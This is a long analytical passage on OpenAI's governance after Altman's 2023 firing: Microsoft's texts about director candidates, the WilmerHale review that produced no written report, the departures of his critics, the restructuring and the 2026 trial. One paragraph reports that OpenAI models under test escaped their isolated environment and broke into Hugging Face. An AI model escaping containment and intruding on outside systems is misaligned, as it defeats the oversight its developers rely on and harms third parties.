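On Tuesday 21 November, while Altman was negotiating with the old board, he exchanged texts about possible directors with three Microsoft executives: Nadella, Kevin Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith. The thread became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. The names were blacked out in the first public version, but a fuller version came out with Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire reviewed it.

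| Candidate | Background | What the thread shows |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google's cloud business | Scott: "strong, strong no" |
| Bing Gordon | Video-game executive, 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him, until Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great", and Nadella liked the message |
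| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her, and Scott agreed |
| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | He offered himself, "not really serious", and Nadella disliked the idea |
| Lawrence Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Altman proposed him, and Smith thought him "too risky a proposition" |

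Nadella admitted in court that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. That was a natural concern for Microsoft, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to share it. Someone who had run Google's cloud business might have been very useful to a board that depended on Microsoft for computing power.

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports him, since none of Microsoft's candidates got a seat that week and Summers got one despite Smith's doubts. But Desmond-Hellmann joined the board less than four months later. Microsoft also gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to board meetings, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI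 Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*.

Nearly all the people in the thread had made their careers running or financing companies. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

Toner had also said that the firing was about trust, not safety, so Nadella's answer was defensible. But directors who know little about how AI models are tested have to rely on the chief executive to explain it, and the old board's complaint was that it could not rely on Altman to do that.

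### How Taylor and Summers got their seats

By Tuesday evening Altman had proposed the board that took over, consisting of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Farrow says Taylor and Summers were chosen in close conversation with Altman. Farrow told The Verge more bluntly that Altman "helped install" the two directors to oversee the inquiry.

The texts support Farrow's claim about the close conversation. Altman told the Microsoft executives that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him", so he had already talked to a man who would soon judge his conduct. When Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, Altman gave him the number.

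"Helped install" is fair too, but it leaves out the other side of the negotiation. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Altman had also complained about the three-man board, which he would hardly have done if he could have chosen it himself. People in a dispute often pick an arbitrator this way, rejecting names until they reach someone both sides can tolerate, and nobody treats that agreement as a sign of bias.

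The comparison isn't perfect, because the old directors were negotiating with very little time and almost no staff left on their side. An arbitrator also wouldn't normally discuss the job in private with one party first. Altman and Summers may have discussed only whether Summers was willing to serve, but if they discussed the accusations, Summers heard Altman's side before he had seen any of the evidence.

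In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. "No," he said, and then, "Nothing to my knowledge." His answer helps OpenAI because he wrote the memos and has never withdrawn them. But when Eddy asked about the integrity of the inquiry, Sutskever said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge, and he could not remember the law firm's name. He does not seem to have looked into the two men's independence himself.

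Altman's influence over the choice of Taylor and Summers probably mattered less than the situation they were entering. They joined the board under a deal meant to bring Altman back and keep OpenAI from collapsing. If they had then decided to remove him, the same employees and investors could have revolted again, and Taylor and Summers would have been responsible for the second crisis. Even directors who had never met Altman would have felt that pressure.

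Of the four directors who fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. He was probably the easiest of them for Altman to accept, because he ran a technology company and had been talking to Murati that weekend about her plan to rehire Altman, and Altman was not known to have tried to remove him. The departing directors had good reason to want him there too. He had read Sutskever's memos and could tell the new directors, Taylor and Summers, what had led to the vote, although the two of them could outvote him.

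### What the old directors got for leaving

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats on the condition that Altman stay off the board and face an inquiry into his conduct. Farrow told The Verge that the directors who had fired Altman demanded the inquiry in return for leaving.

These were real concessions, since nearly the whole company backed Altman. While he was off the board, he could not vote on his own case or on the choice of new directors. The inquiry also gave the old directors a second chance to explain themselves. They had failed to give their reasons in November, and a respected law firm might convince employees and investors with the same evidence.

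The deal was weak because Toner and McCauley relied on other people to carry it out. Once they resigned, they had no vote on which lawyers to hire or what to publish. If they asked for a written report, they did not get one. Altman rejoined the board in less than four months.

### The directors who joined in March 2024

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was over and that three new directors were joining the board:

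- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nadella's suggestion from November, who was also a director of the drug company Pfizer.
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former president of Sony Entertainment.
- Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

Altman rejoined the board at the same time. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that Brockman would too, but OpenAI announced a seat only for Altman. Gerut also noted that all three newcomers were women, which could be read as a response to criticism that the board had been all male since Toner and McCauley left.

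The appointments made it harder to dismiss Altman. Two votes would have been enough on the three-man board. With seven directors, including Altman, his opponents would need four of the other six. Enlarging a board normally has this effect, and a company of OpenAI's importance could hardly have kept a board of three for long.

Seligman had advised Bill and Hillary Clinton as a lawyer, and Desmond-Hellmann had sat on Facebook's board. People with such experience know when to hire advisers and how to announce bad news, which the old directors did not. It was less clear that they could notice when someone had misdescribed a safety panel's decision, as Toner had noticed with the GPT-4 features.

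The board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and created several committees, including one on OpenAI's mission and strategy. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing, a sensible response to the events of 2023, when executives with complaints had to take screenshots to individual directors in secret.

In February 2024 OpenAI also addressed the startup fund that had surprised the old directors. It said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By April he no longer owned the fund. This fits Altman's statement that he did not profit from it, but it doesn't explain why nobody had told the directors about the arrangement.

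The board is more mixed than Tech Brew suggests when it says, in its summary of the New Yorker article, that Altman's allies now fill it. D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman, is still a director, and Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann. Farrow also told The Verge that Altman's trustworthiness is a matter of "active concern within OpenAI's board", which would be odd if the directors were all loyal to Altman.

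A stronger objection is that most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. In October 2026, nine of the 11 did, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. They are supposed to put the nonprofit's mission first while also looking after a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board.

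### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, two senior partners in its New York office, led the work and reported to a special board committee that Taylor and Summers chaired. Leaving the inquiry to the newcomers made sense because D'Angelo had taken part in the events under investigation.

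WilmerHale was well known for corporate investigations, including those into the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. That month it was also being criticized for coaching two university presidents before a disastrous hearing in Congress. According to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*, Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, said that the OpenAI inquiry "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He was guessing, as an outsider commenting before the review had reached any conclusions, but OpenAI did need investors and staff to believe that the crisis was over.

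The lawyers' review took three months and was much more thorough than anything the old board did before voting. According to OpenAI, they conducted dozens of interviews with members of the old board, executives, the old board's advisers and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Sutskever testified that they interviewed him. Taylor and Summers wrote that Toner and McCauley had given "ample input".

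People close to the inquiry nevertheless complained about its scope, according to the New Yorker article. OpenAI says the committee hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman, which could mean only how the board came to fire Altman, and not whether he habitually misled people. But OpenAI also says the lawyers evaluated the management and governance issues people had raised with the old board, along with others they found themselves, which suggests a broader review.

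This second description would cover nearly everything in Sutskever's memos and the independent directors' complaints. The lawyers may well have reached a firm view on whether Altman misreported the safety approvals for GPT-4 or made up Jason Kwon's legal advice. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention either episode, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the lawyers examined them.

### "Did not mandate removal"

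OpenAI published two main conclusions from WilmerHale's review, that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Gerut took this to mean that the board was allowed to fire Altman but should not have. The second claim goes further than the finding, which does not establish whether firing him or keeping him would have been better. Conduct mandates removal only if it leaves the directors no other acceptable choice. Directors can have good reasons to fire a chief executive they could also have kept, and most firings are probably of this kind.

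The finding that the board acted within its discretion is also modest, since the directors could have dismissed Altman for losing their trust even if he had never told them anything false.

Both findings could therefore be true whether Altman was honest and his directors misunderstood him, or he misled them several times about matters that WilmerHale did not think serious enough to require his dismissal. Some readers have argued that the lawyers must have found no lies, because lying to a board would surely require removal. They may be right, but their argument assumes a standard that OpenAI never published. Lawyers might reasonably hesitate to say that a board must fire a chief executive over a few false statements, especially after the previous board fired Altman and he returned.

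The summary attributes the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board, a carefully neutral phrase that blames no one. Trust can break down because one person lies or because another is too suspicious, so the phrase leaves open whether Altman had lied, which was what people wanted to know. Gerut wrote on the day of the announcement that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or how it had led to Altman's dismissal.

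WilmerHale also concluded that the old directors' announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their decision and their reasons for it. The lawyers therefore believed that Altman's candour was the directors' real reason for firing him, though this doesn't show that the directors were right about it. Anyone who thinks they used candour as a pretext has to explain why a firm hired by the new board, with access to their documents, disagreed.

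The review also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. This cleared Altman of the worst suspicions, after months of speculation about fraud or a dangerous discovery.

But the list omits what Altman told his own directors, which is what they had complained about. Under the review's categories, even the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals could count as a matter of trust rather than product safety, although it was about a safety review. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dispute.

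WilmerHale criticised the old board for rushing the decision, giving no advance notice to the people most affected, and neither conducting a full inquiry nor letting Altman answer its concerns. The firm found that the board had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. That finding matches what the directors have said. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI," as Fortune (2023) reported.

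After hearing the findings, the special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed its full confidence in both. Taylor said that "we" had reached this conclusion unanimously. If he meant the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo may have changed his mind because of what the lawyers found, or he may have still distrusted Altman but decided that trying to remove him again would be worse for OpenAI than keeping him.

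### No written report

The New Yorker article's main revelation about the review is that WilmerHale never produced a written report. Farrow told The Verge that he and Marantz had confirmed that the lawyers gave their findings only in oral briefings, and that the public received only OpenAI's press release of about 800 words. He said many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary and many people at OpenAI were shocked. He contrasted it with the firm's work on Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages.

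The comparison is a little unfair. Enron and WorldCom were public companies whose shareholders had lost fortunes through accounting fraud, and regulators were investigating both. OpenAI was private, and the review did not find fraud. Private companies often keep internal investigations confidential, and their lawyers sometimes avoid writing a full report because an opponent might obtain it in a lawsuit. OpenAI had reason to worry about this, since it was facing Musk's lawsuit before the end of 2024.

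The article also reports that the lawyers defended their work and that one of the new directors thought no written report was needed. That position is reasonable if the purpose of the review was to help a few directors decide whether to keep their chief executive. Taylor and Summers could question the lawyers directly and ask to see particular documents. A long report might have told them little more, and it could have exposed employees who had criticised Altman in confidence.

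But the inquiry had a wider purpose. The old directors had given up their seats partly to get it, and hundreds of employees had been told almost nothing about why Altman was fired. OpenAI is also controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to the public. The board could have served that wider purpose without publishing everyone's testimony or naming any witnesses, by releasing a few pages on what Altman had told the directors about the GPT-4 features and whether the lawyers thought it was true.

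Confidentiality also doesn't explain the lack of a private report, because the board could have commissioned one and kept it to itself. The risk of a lawsuit is a better explanation, but only because a written report might have contained something OpenAI did not want its opponents to read. This need not have been proof that Altman lied, since almost any honest account of those months would have embarrassed somebody.

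Without a report, later directors have to rely on what other people remember. Of the two directors who oversaw the inquiry, only Taylor is still on the board. Summers resigned in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A new director who wants to know what WilmerHale concluded about a particular episode can ask Taylor or the lawyers, but has no agreed account to check their memories against.

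Farrow links the missing report to another dispute about OpenAI's records. He told The Verge that a director apparently wanted to vote against turning the original nonprofit into a for-profit, that a lawyer at the meeting warned that a no vote could attract too much scrutiny, and that the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this. If Farrow is right, the missing report looks more like part of a habit of keeping awkward facts out of the files. However, he gave too little detail in the interview to judge the episode independently.

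### Who heard the findings

Farrow and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone other than Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing. According to Farrow, Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received it. A person with direct knowledge of the situation told the reporters that this was "simply a lie".

Farrow thinks Altman's statement was untrue, though he allows that Altman may have been misinformed. This is quite possible, because Altman was the subject of the inquiry and should not have been deciding who heard its results. He may have assumed that new directors were routinely briefed. But he himself joined the board after the review. He had been a director for two years by the time the article appeared, and could easily have asked a colleague before answering.

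OpenAI's own summary fits the anonymous source's account better than Altman's. It says that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times, and that the committee expressed its confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings", but it does not mention the lawyers briefing anyone else on the board. The new directors could have been briefed later, since OpenAI published the summary on the day they were announced. But Farrow said some directors have complained that "that briefing should have happened", which suggests they did not get one.

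The question could matter in court. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders demand to inspect certain company records. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders might use this law to ask for the documents behind the review. The review produced no written report, but shareholders could ask what the directors had relied on when they kept Altman in his job. It would be awkward for OpenAI if most of those directors had never heard the findings.

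Some of Altman's backers also seem to have expected more from the review. Farrow described a prominent investor who had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 and now thought that nobody had taken him "out behind the woodshed" (scolded him severely in private) after the review. The board could have kept Altman and still told him plainly that he must not mislead it again. It may have done so in private, but the published summary contains no criticism of him.

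### Taylor and Summers's reply

Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist in 2024, after Toner and McCauley had argued there that AI companies could not govern themselves. They wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They said their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review, and that they had carefully considered what Toner and McCauley told the lawyers conducting it. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the lawyers had already examined thoroughly.

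This would be a good answer if the lawyers' conclusions on those matters were public. Toner had made specific claims, about the startup fund for example, and Taylor and Summers could have said which of them the review found false. They did respond to her point about ChatGPT by noting that the model behind it had been available for more than eight months, but this doesn't contradict her claim that the board had no warning of the launch.

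Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. In support, they quoted its finding that the old board's decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety. That finding is about the old directors' motives and doesn't show whether OpenAI had safety problems or whether Altman had described its safety reviews accurately.

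Their best evidence was their own experience. In six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They had seen far more of him than outside directors usually see of a chief executive, and neither man had any obvious reason to praise one who was deceiving him. But Altman was under investigation for the first three of those months and knew that these two men would decide whether he kept his job. Almost anyone in that position would have been careful to keep them informed. Toner's complaints were about 2022 and 2023, when Altman had much less reason to think that his directors were checking what he told them.

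## What happened to Altman's critics

Taylor and Summers published their defence of Altman at the end of May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a safety team together, had resigned from OpenAI about two weeks earlier. Toner and McCauley had already left, and Murati followed in September. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes Altman settling back into his role while most of the directors who had removed him left. Farrow and Marantz draw a stronger conclusion, that Altman's return sidelined his critics.

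Nobody disputes that these people left, but it is harder to show that they left because they had criticised Altman. Well-known AI researchers had other reasons to move in 2024, when investors would put a billion dollars into a company with no product. Even so, of the five people most responsible for the firing (the four directors who voted for it and Murati), only D'Angelo still had a role at OpenAI by October 2024.

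### Toner and McCauley

Toner and McCauley are the simplest case, because they gave up their seats in the deal that brought Altman back. No inference is needed.

Both former directors have criticised OpenAI in print and under oath. But their first-hand knowledge of Altman's conduct ends in November 2023, so they can't say whether he treated the new board any better than he treated them.

D'Angelo is an exception because he kept his board seat, but he has said so little in public that outsiders can't tell whether he is still critical of Altman.

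### Sutskever

A week after his return, Altman wrote to staff that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that the two sides were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. Sutskever stayed on staff for almost six months but took little part in the company's daily work, and on 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving.

When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why he left, he answered that he had "a big new vision" and thought a new company would suit it better. He announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, a month after he left. The lawyer then asked about the value of Sutskever's shares and did not ask about the six months.

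The "big new vision" explains why Sutskever started a company, but not why he had stopped working at OpenAI. The documents show that he lost his board seat and then largely disappeared from OpenAI. It is reasonable to infer that Altman pushed him out, but there is a more mundane possibility. Sutskever had tried to fire the chief executive and then publicly apologised for it, so he may have found it hard to return to work whether or not anyone kept him out. The two men also spoke well after he left. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that their last conversation had been perhaps ten months or a year earlier.

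When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. Two years later he told a jury that he stood by his charge that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". He may have changed his mind twice, but more likely he was being polite when he left, so the farewell message is weak evidence of what he believed. He also owned a great many OpenAI shares, which may also have influenced him.

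### Leike

Unlike Sutskever and Murati, Jan Leike publicly blamed the company when he left. He wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He added that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic.

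His reasons are therefore well documented, at least as he saw them. But he is an imperfect example of a critic who lost out when Altman returned, because in November 2023 he sided with the staff against the directors and publicly called on the old board to resign. He fell out with the leadership afterwards.

This arguably makes his criticism more serious. Leike had no failed coup to justify, and he had seen and disliked what happened to safety research in the months when no director was likely to challenge Altman. But team leaders at AI companies commonly want more computing power than their employer will give them, and his post did not accuse Altman of dishonesty. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

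### Murati

Murati went back to being chief technology officer and kept the job for ten months. She presented GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's biggest launches of 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure. Her role in the launch suggests she had not been sidelined.

Mira Murati resigned on 25 September 2024, writing that she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a research vice-president, resigned the same day. Altman said the three had decided independently.

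Her testimony gives some support to a less friendly version of her departure. Bloomberg Government reported that she said under oath that Altman had "undermined" her, which would have given her a motive to leave. Her position must also have become uncomfortable in March 2024, when the press revealed that she had taken complaints about him to the old board. But she was testifying about working for Altman, and nobody has produced evidence that he forced her out or that she resigned in protest. Farrow and Marantz may be right about her, but her case supports their conclusion less strongly than Sutskever's does.

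### The teams that closed

OpenAI also closed the teams some of these people had run. Sutskever and Leike had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Within days of their resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

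OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, which is less than "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power", as people often shorten it. The company's supply of chips was growing very quickly, so the promised amount would soon have been a much smaller share of the total. OpenAI also had until 2027 to deliver, and could have said in May 2024 that it was merely behind, but it lost that excuse by closing the team after ten months. A company can use computing power for safety without a team by that name, but then outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise.

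The AGI-readiness team closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. It had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for the systems OpenAI was trying to build. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He said he was leaving to publish more freely and to be more independent of the industry.

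The two closures left fewer people at OpenAI whose main job was to ask whether it should slow down. Neither shows that Altman was punishing his critics, because Brundage was not part of the fight over the firing and companies often break up a team when its leader leaves.

Safety staff have kept leaving. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving in July 2026 during a wider change of leadership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). That autumn OpenAI also fired safety staff. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. These events came so long after the Blip that they are hard to attribute to Altman's return.

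### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a financial reason to keep quiet. Vox reported that month that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

The threat worked because much of an employee's pay came as a stake in the company. Company documents allowed OpenAI to cancel a former employee's stake or exclude that person from the tender offers that turned stakes into cash. A former employee who wanted to speak could lose most of what they had earned, even if OpenAI never formally canceled their stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

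Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote on X. Vox then published company documents from 2023, which he had signed, that gave OpenAI these powers. His signature does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. But the episode resembles the complaints in Sutskever's memos, where Altman's statement was wrong and the question was whether he knew it.

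OpenAI dropped the clause and wrote to former employees releasing them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise had been mutual.

Farrow attributed the silence of those years largely to cowardice, but some of the people who kept quiet may have signed one of these agreements, and speaking out would have risked their savings as well as their careers. Toner had never owned a share in OpenAI, which probably helps explain why she spoke out early.

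### The tax form

Farrow also reports that OpenAI stopped mentioning safety among its most significant activities on its nonprofit tax form.

No one can tell from a few lines on a tax form how many people are working on safety, and OpenAI's legal purpose has not changed. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's mission still includes "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

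Bret Taylor's testimony suggests an innocent explanation for the missing word. Asked at the 2026 trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that the for-profit company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain (2026), the advocates who had opposed OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, objected to this answer. Their objection is reasonable, because the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure gave the nonprofit the final say on safety. If its chairman thinks of it mainly as a grantmaker, the word seems less likely to have been left out by clerical mistake.

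### What the restructuring gave the nonprofit

The old board's power to fire Altman came from OpenAI's nonprofit structure, and in 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, worked with her. After they pressed the company, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new public benefit corporation.

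The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the restructuring much richer. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. By the end of 2025 the stake and the warrant were together worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and the Foundation gave out about $41 million in grants that year. *The New York Times* now ranks it as the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

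Whether this was a good bargain depends on how valuable AGI turns out to be. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps, which would have been worth a vast sum if OpenAI had succeeded completely. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI, under which its directors could have kept AGI off the market. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the loss of that option "poignant". The same advocates worry that the warrant will tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

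The attorneys general did not object to the restructuring, but they set conditions. These are the main ones in the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
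- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of it.
- OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, and the nonprofit must warn the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own power to appoint directors.

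On paper, the safety committee is stronger than the Deployment Safety Board. Altman's old directors had to ask for that panel's records to find out what it had approved, whereas this committee can stop a release itself. But outside safety and security, the company's directors no longer have to put the mission ahead of profit, as they did before 2025. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which matters count as safety and security.

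Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. The old board had tried to do roughly that in November 2023 but failed. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 provides some evidence on a smaller scale. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

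### OpenAI's reply on safety

OpenAI has answered the complaint that it has abandoned safety by saying, in effect, that the work has moved. Taylor testified that this work is done inside the company, and OpenAI says the committee oversees safety and security across the whole organization.

The arrangement ran into trouble in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards, revise the Preparedness Framework (its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release) and slow its training of models in the meantime.

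This was a more substantial response than a press release, since slowing down costs money. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee before the attack about earlier escapes, and found no sign that the committee had its own staff. If it has none, Kolter and his colleagues have the same weakness Toner and McCauley had as part-time directors who learn about safety problems mostly from the company they are supposed to check.

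### Who can dismiss Altman now

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could fire the chief executive themselves, but now they appoint the company's directors, who decide whether to keep him. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities.

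Schizer also analysed OpenAI's new bylaws. Two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors must now agree to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a newsletter item that summarises his analysis. The agreement with California's attorney general has detailed rules about directors but none about dismissing the chief executive.

The new rule sounds much harder to meet than a simple majority. The table shows how the difference depends on the size of the board, assuming that every director votes, that Altman backs himself where he has a vote, and that exactly two-thirds is enough.

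| Date and rule | Voters other than Altman | Votes needed to dismiss him | Allies he needs to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: majority of the nonprofit's board | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| May 2026: two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| October 2026: the same rule, after the board grew | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| October 2026: if a majority of the Foundation's board still decided | 10 | 6 | 5 |

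In May 2026 Altman was, if anything, slightly easier to remove than he had been in 2023, because he could not vote on his own dismissal. Schizer thought Altman needed only two allies. That doesn't fit the rule as the newsletter gives it, though it would be right if Altman had a vote or if the bylaws require more than two-thirds.

The rule began to matter more in July, when OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the company was considering a stock-market listing in 2027. With two more directors, Altman's opponents need two more votes. Both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. That gives them an interest in stability at OpenAI, though it doesn't make them Altman's allies.

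The Foundation could get around the two-thirds rule by replacing the company's directors, which it can do at any time, and the new directors could then dismiss Altman. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so some of them would have to vote to replace themselves or one another. The Foundation would find it hard to do this as quickly and secretly as the old board acted in 2023.

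Investors could only threaten and plead in 2023, but they now have a formal power too. A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors of the company, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the shares, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. If votes follow shares, together they could have reached two-thirds without the Foundation, but not without Microsoft. They could use such a vote to remove a director who angered them as much as Toner and McCauley did.

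In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and is openly worried about the company, to its board and Kolter's committee. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). His appointment suggests that the company was not set on shutting out every critic. But he joined only the Foundation's board, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026) also notes. He and Kolter can stop OpenAI from releasing a model if their committee agrees, but under the new bylaws neither has a vote on whether Altman keeps his job.

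## Altman's answers and the 2026 trial

Altman gave his side of the story to Farrow and Marantz before their article appeared, to the public in a blog post four days afterwards, and to a jury in May 2026. He conceded the most in the blog post, which he wrote within hours of an attack on his home, and the least in court, where an admission could have led to him losing his job.

### What he told the reporters

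In the WNYC Studios interview, Farrow said Altman admitted to the reporters having had some of the problems his critics described, and traced them to a dislike of conflict and a habit of trying to please people. Altman also said he had changed over time. Farrow thought he was addressing the subject more sincerely than before.

This would explain many of the conflicting assurances in Sutskever's memo without Altman having planned them. It is a weaker explanation for the small untruths that Farrow heard about, such as a boast about table tennis, which wouldn't have spared anyone's feelings. Altman apparently told colleagues that he was a champion player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He says this was probably a joke, and it may well have been. Farrow mentioned it because so many sources said that Altman misled people even when he had no reason to.

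Altman's claim to have changed is hard to check, because the people who know most about his conduct in 2023 no longer work with him. But the reporters described two episodes from 2026 that resemble earlier accounts of his conduct. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its AI, Marantz said, Altman publicly supported Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract, which OpenAI then got. In the other episode, OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon on the day it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide some of its models. Microsoft executives told Farrow that the two announcements could not both be true.

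Neither episode proves that Altman lied. Companies usually keep negotiations private and often interpret their contracts in their own favor. Microsoft later joined a calmer statement that OpenAI understood its legal obligations. Still, Microsoft's complaint is much like the one Altman's executives made in 2023, and it comes from people who had no part in firing him and offered him a job when the old board fired him.

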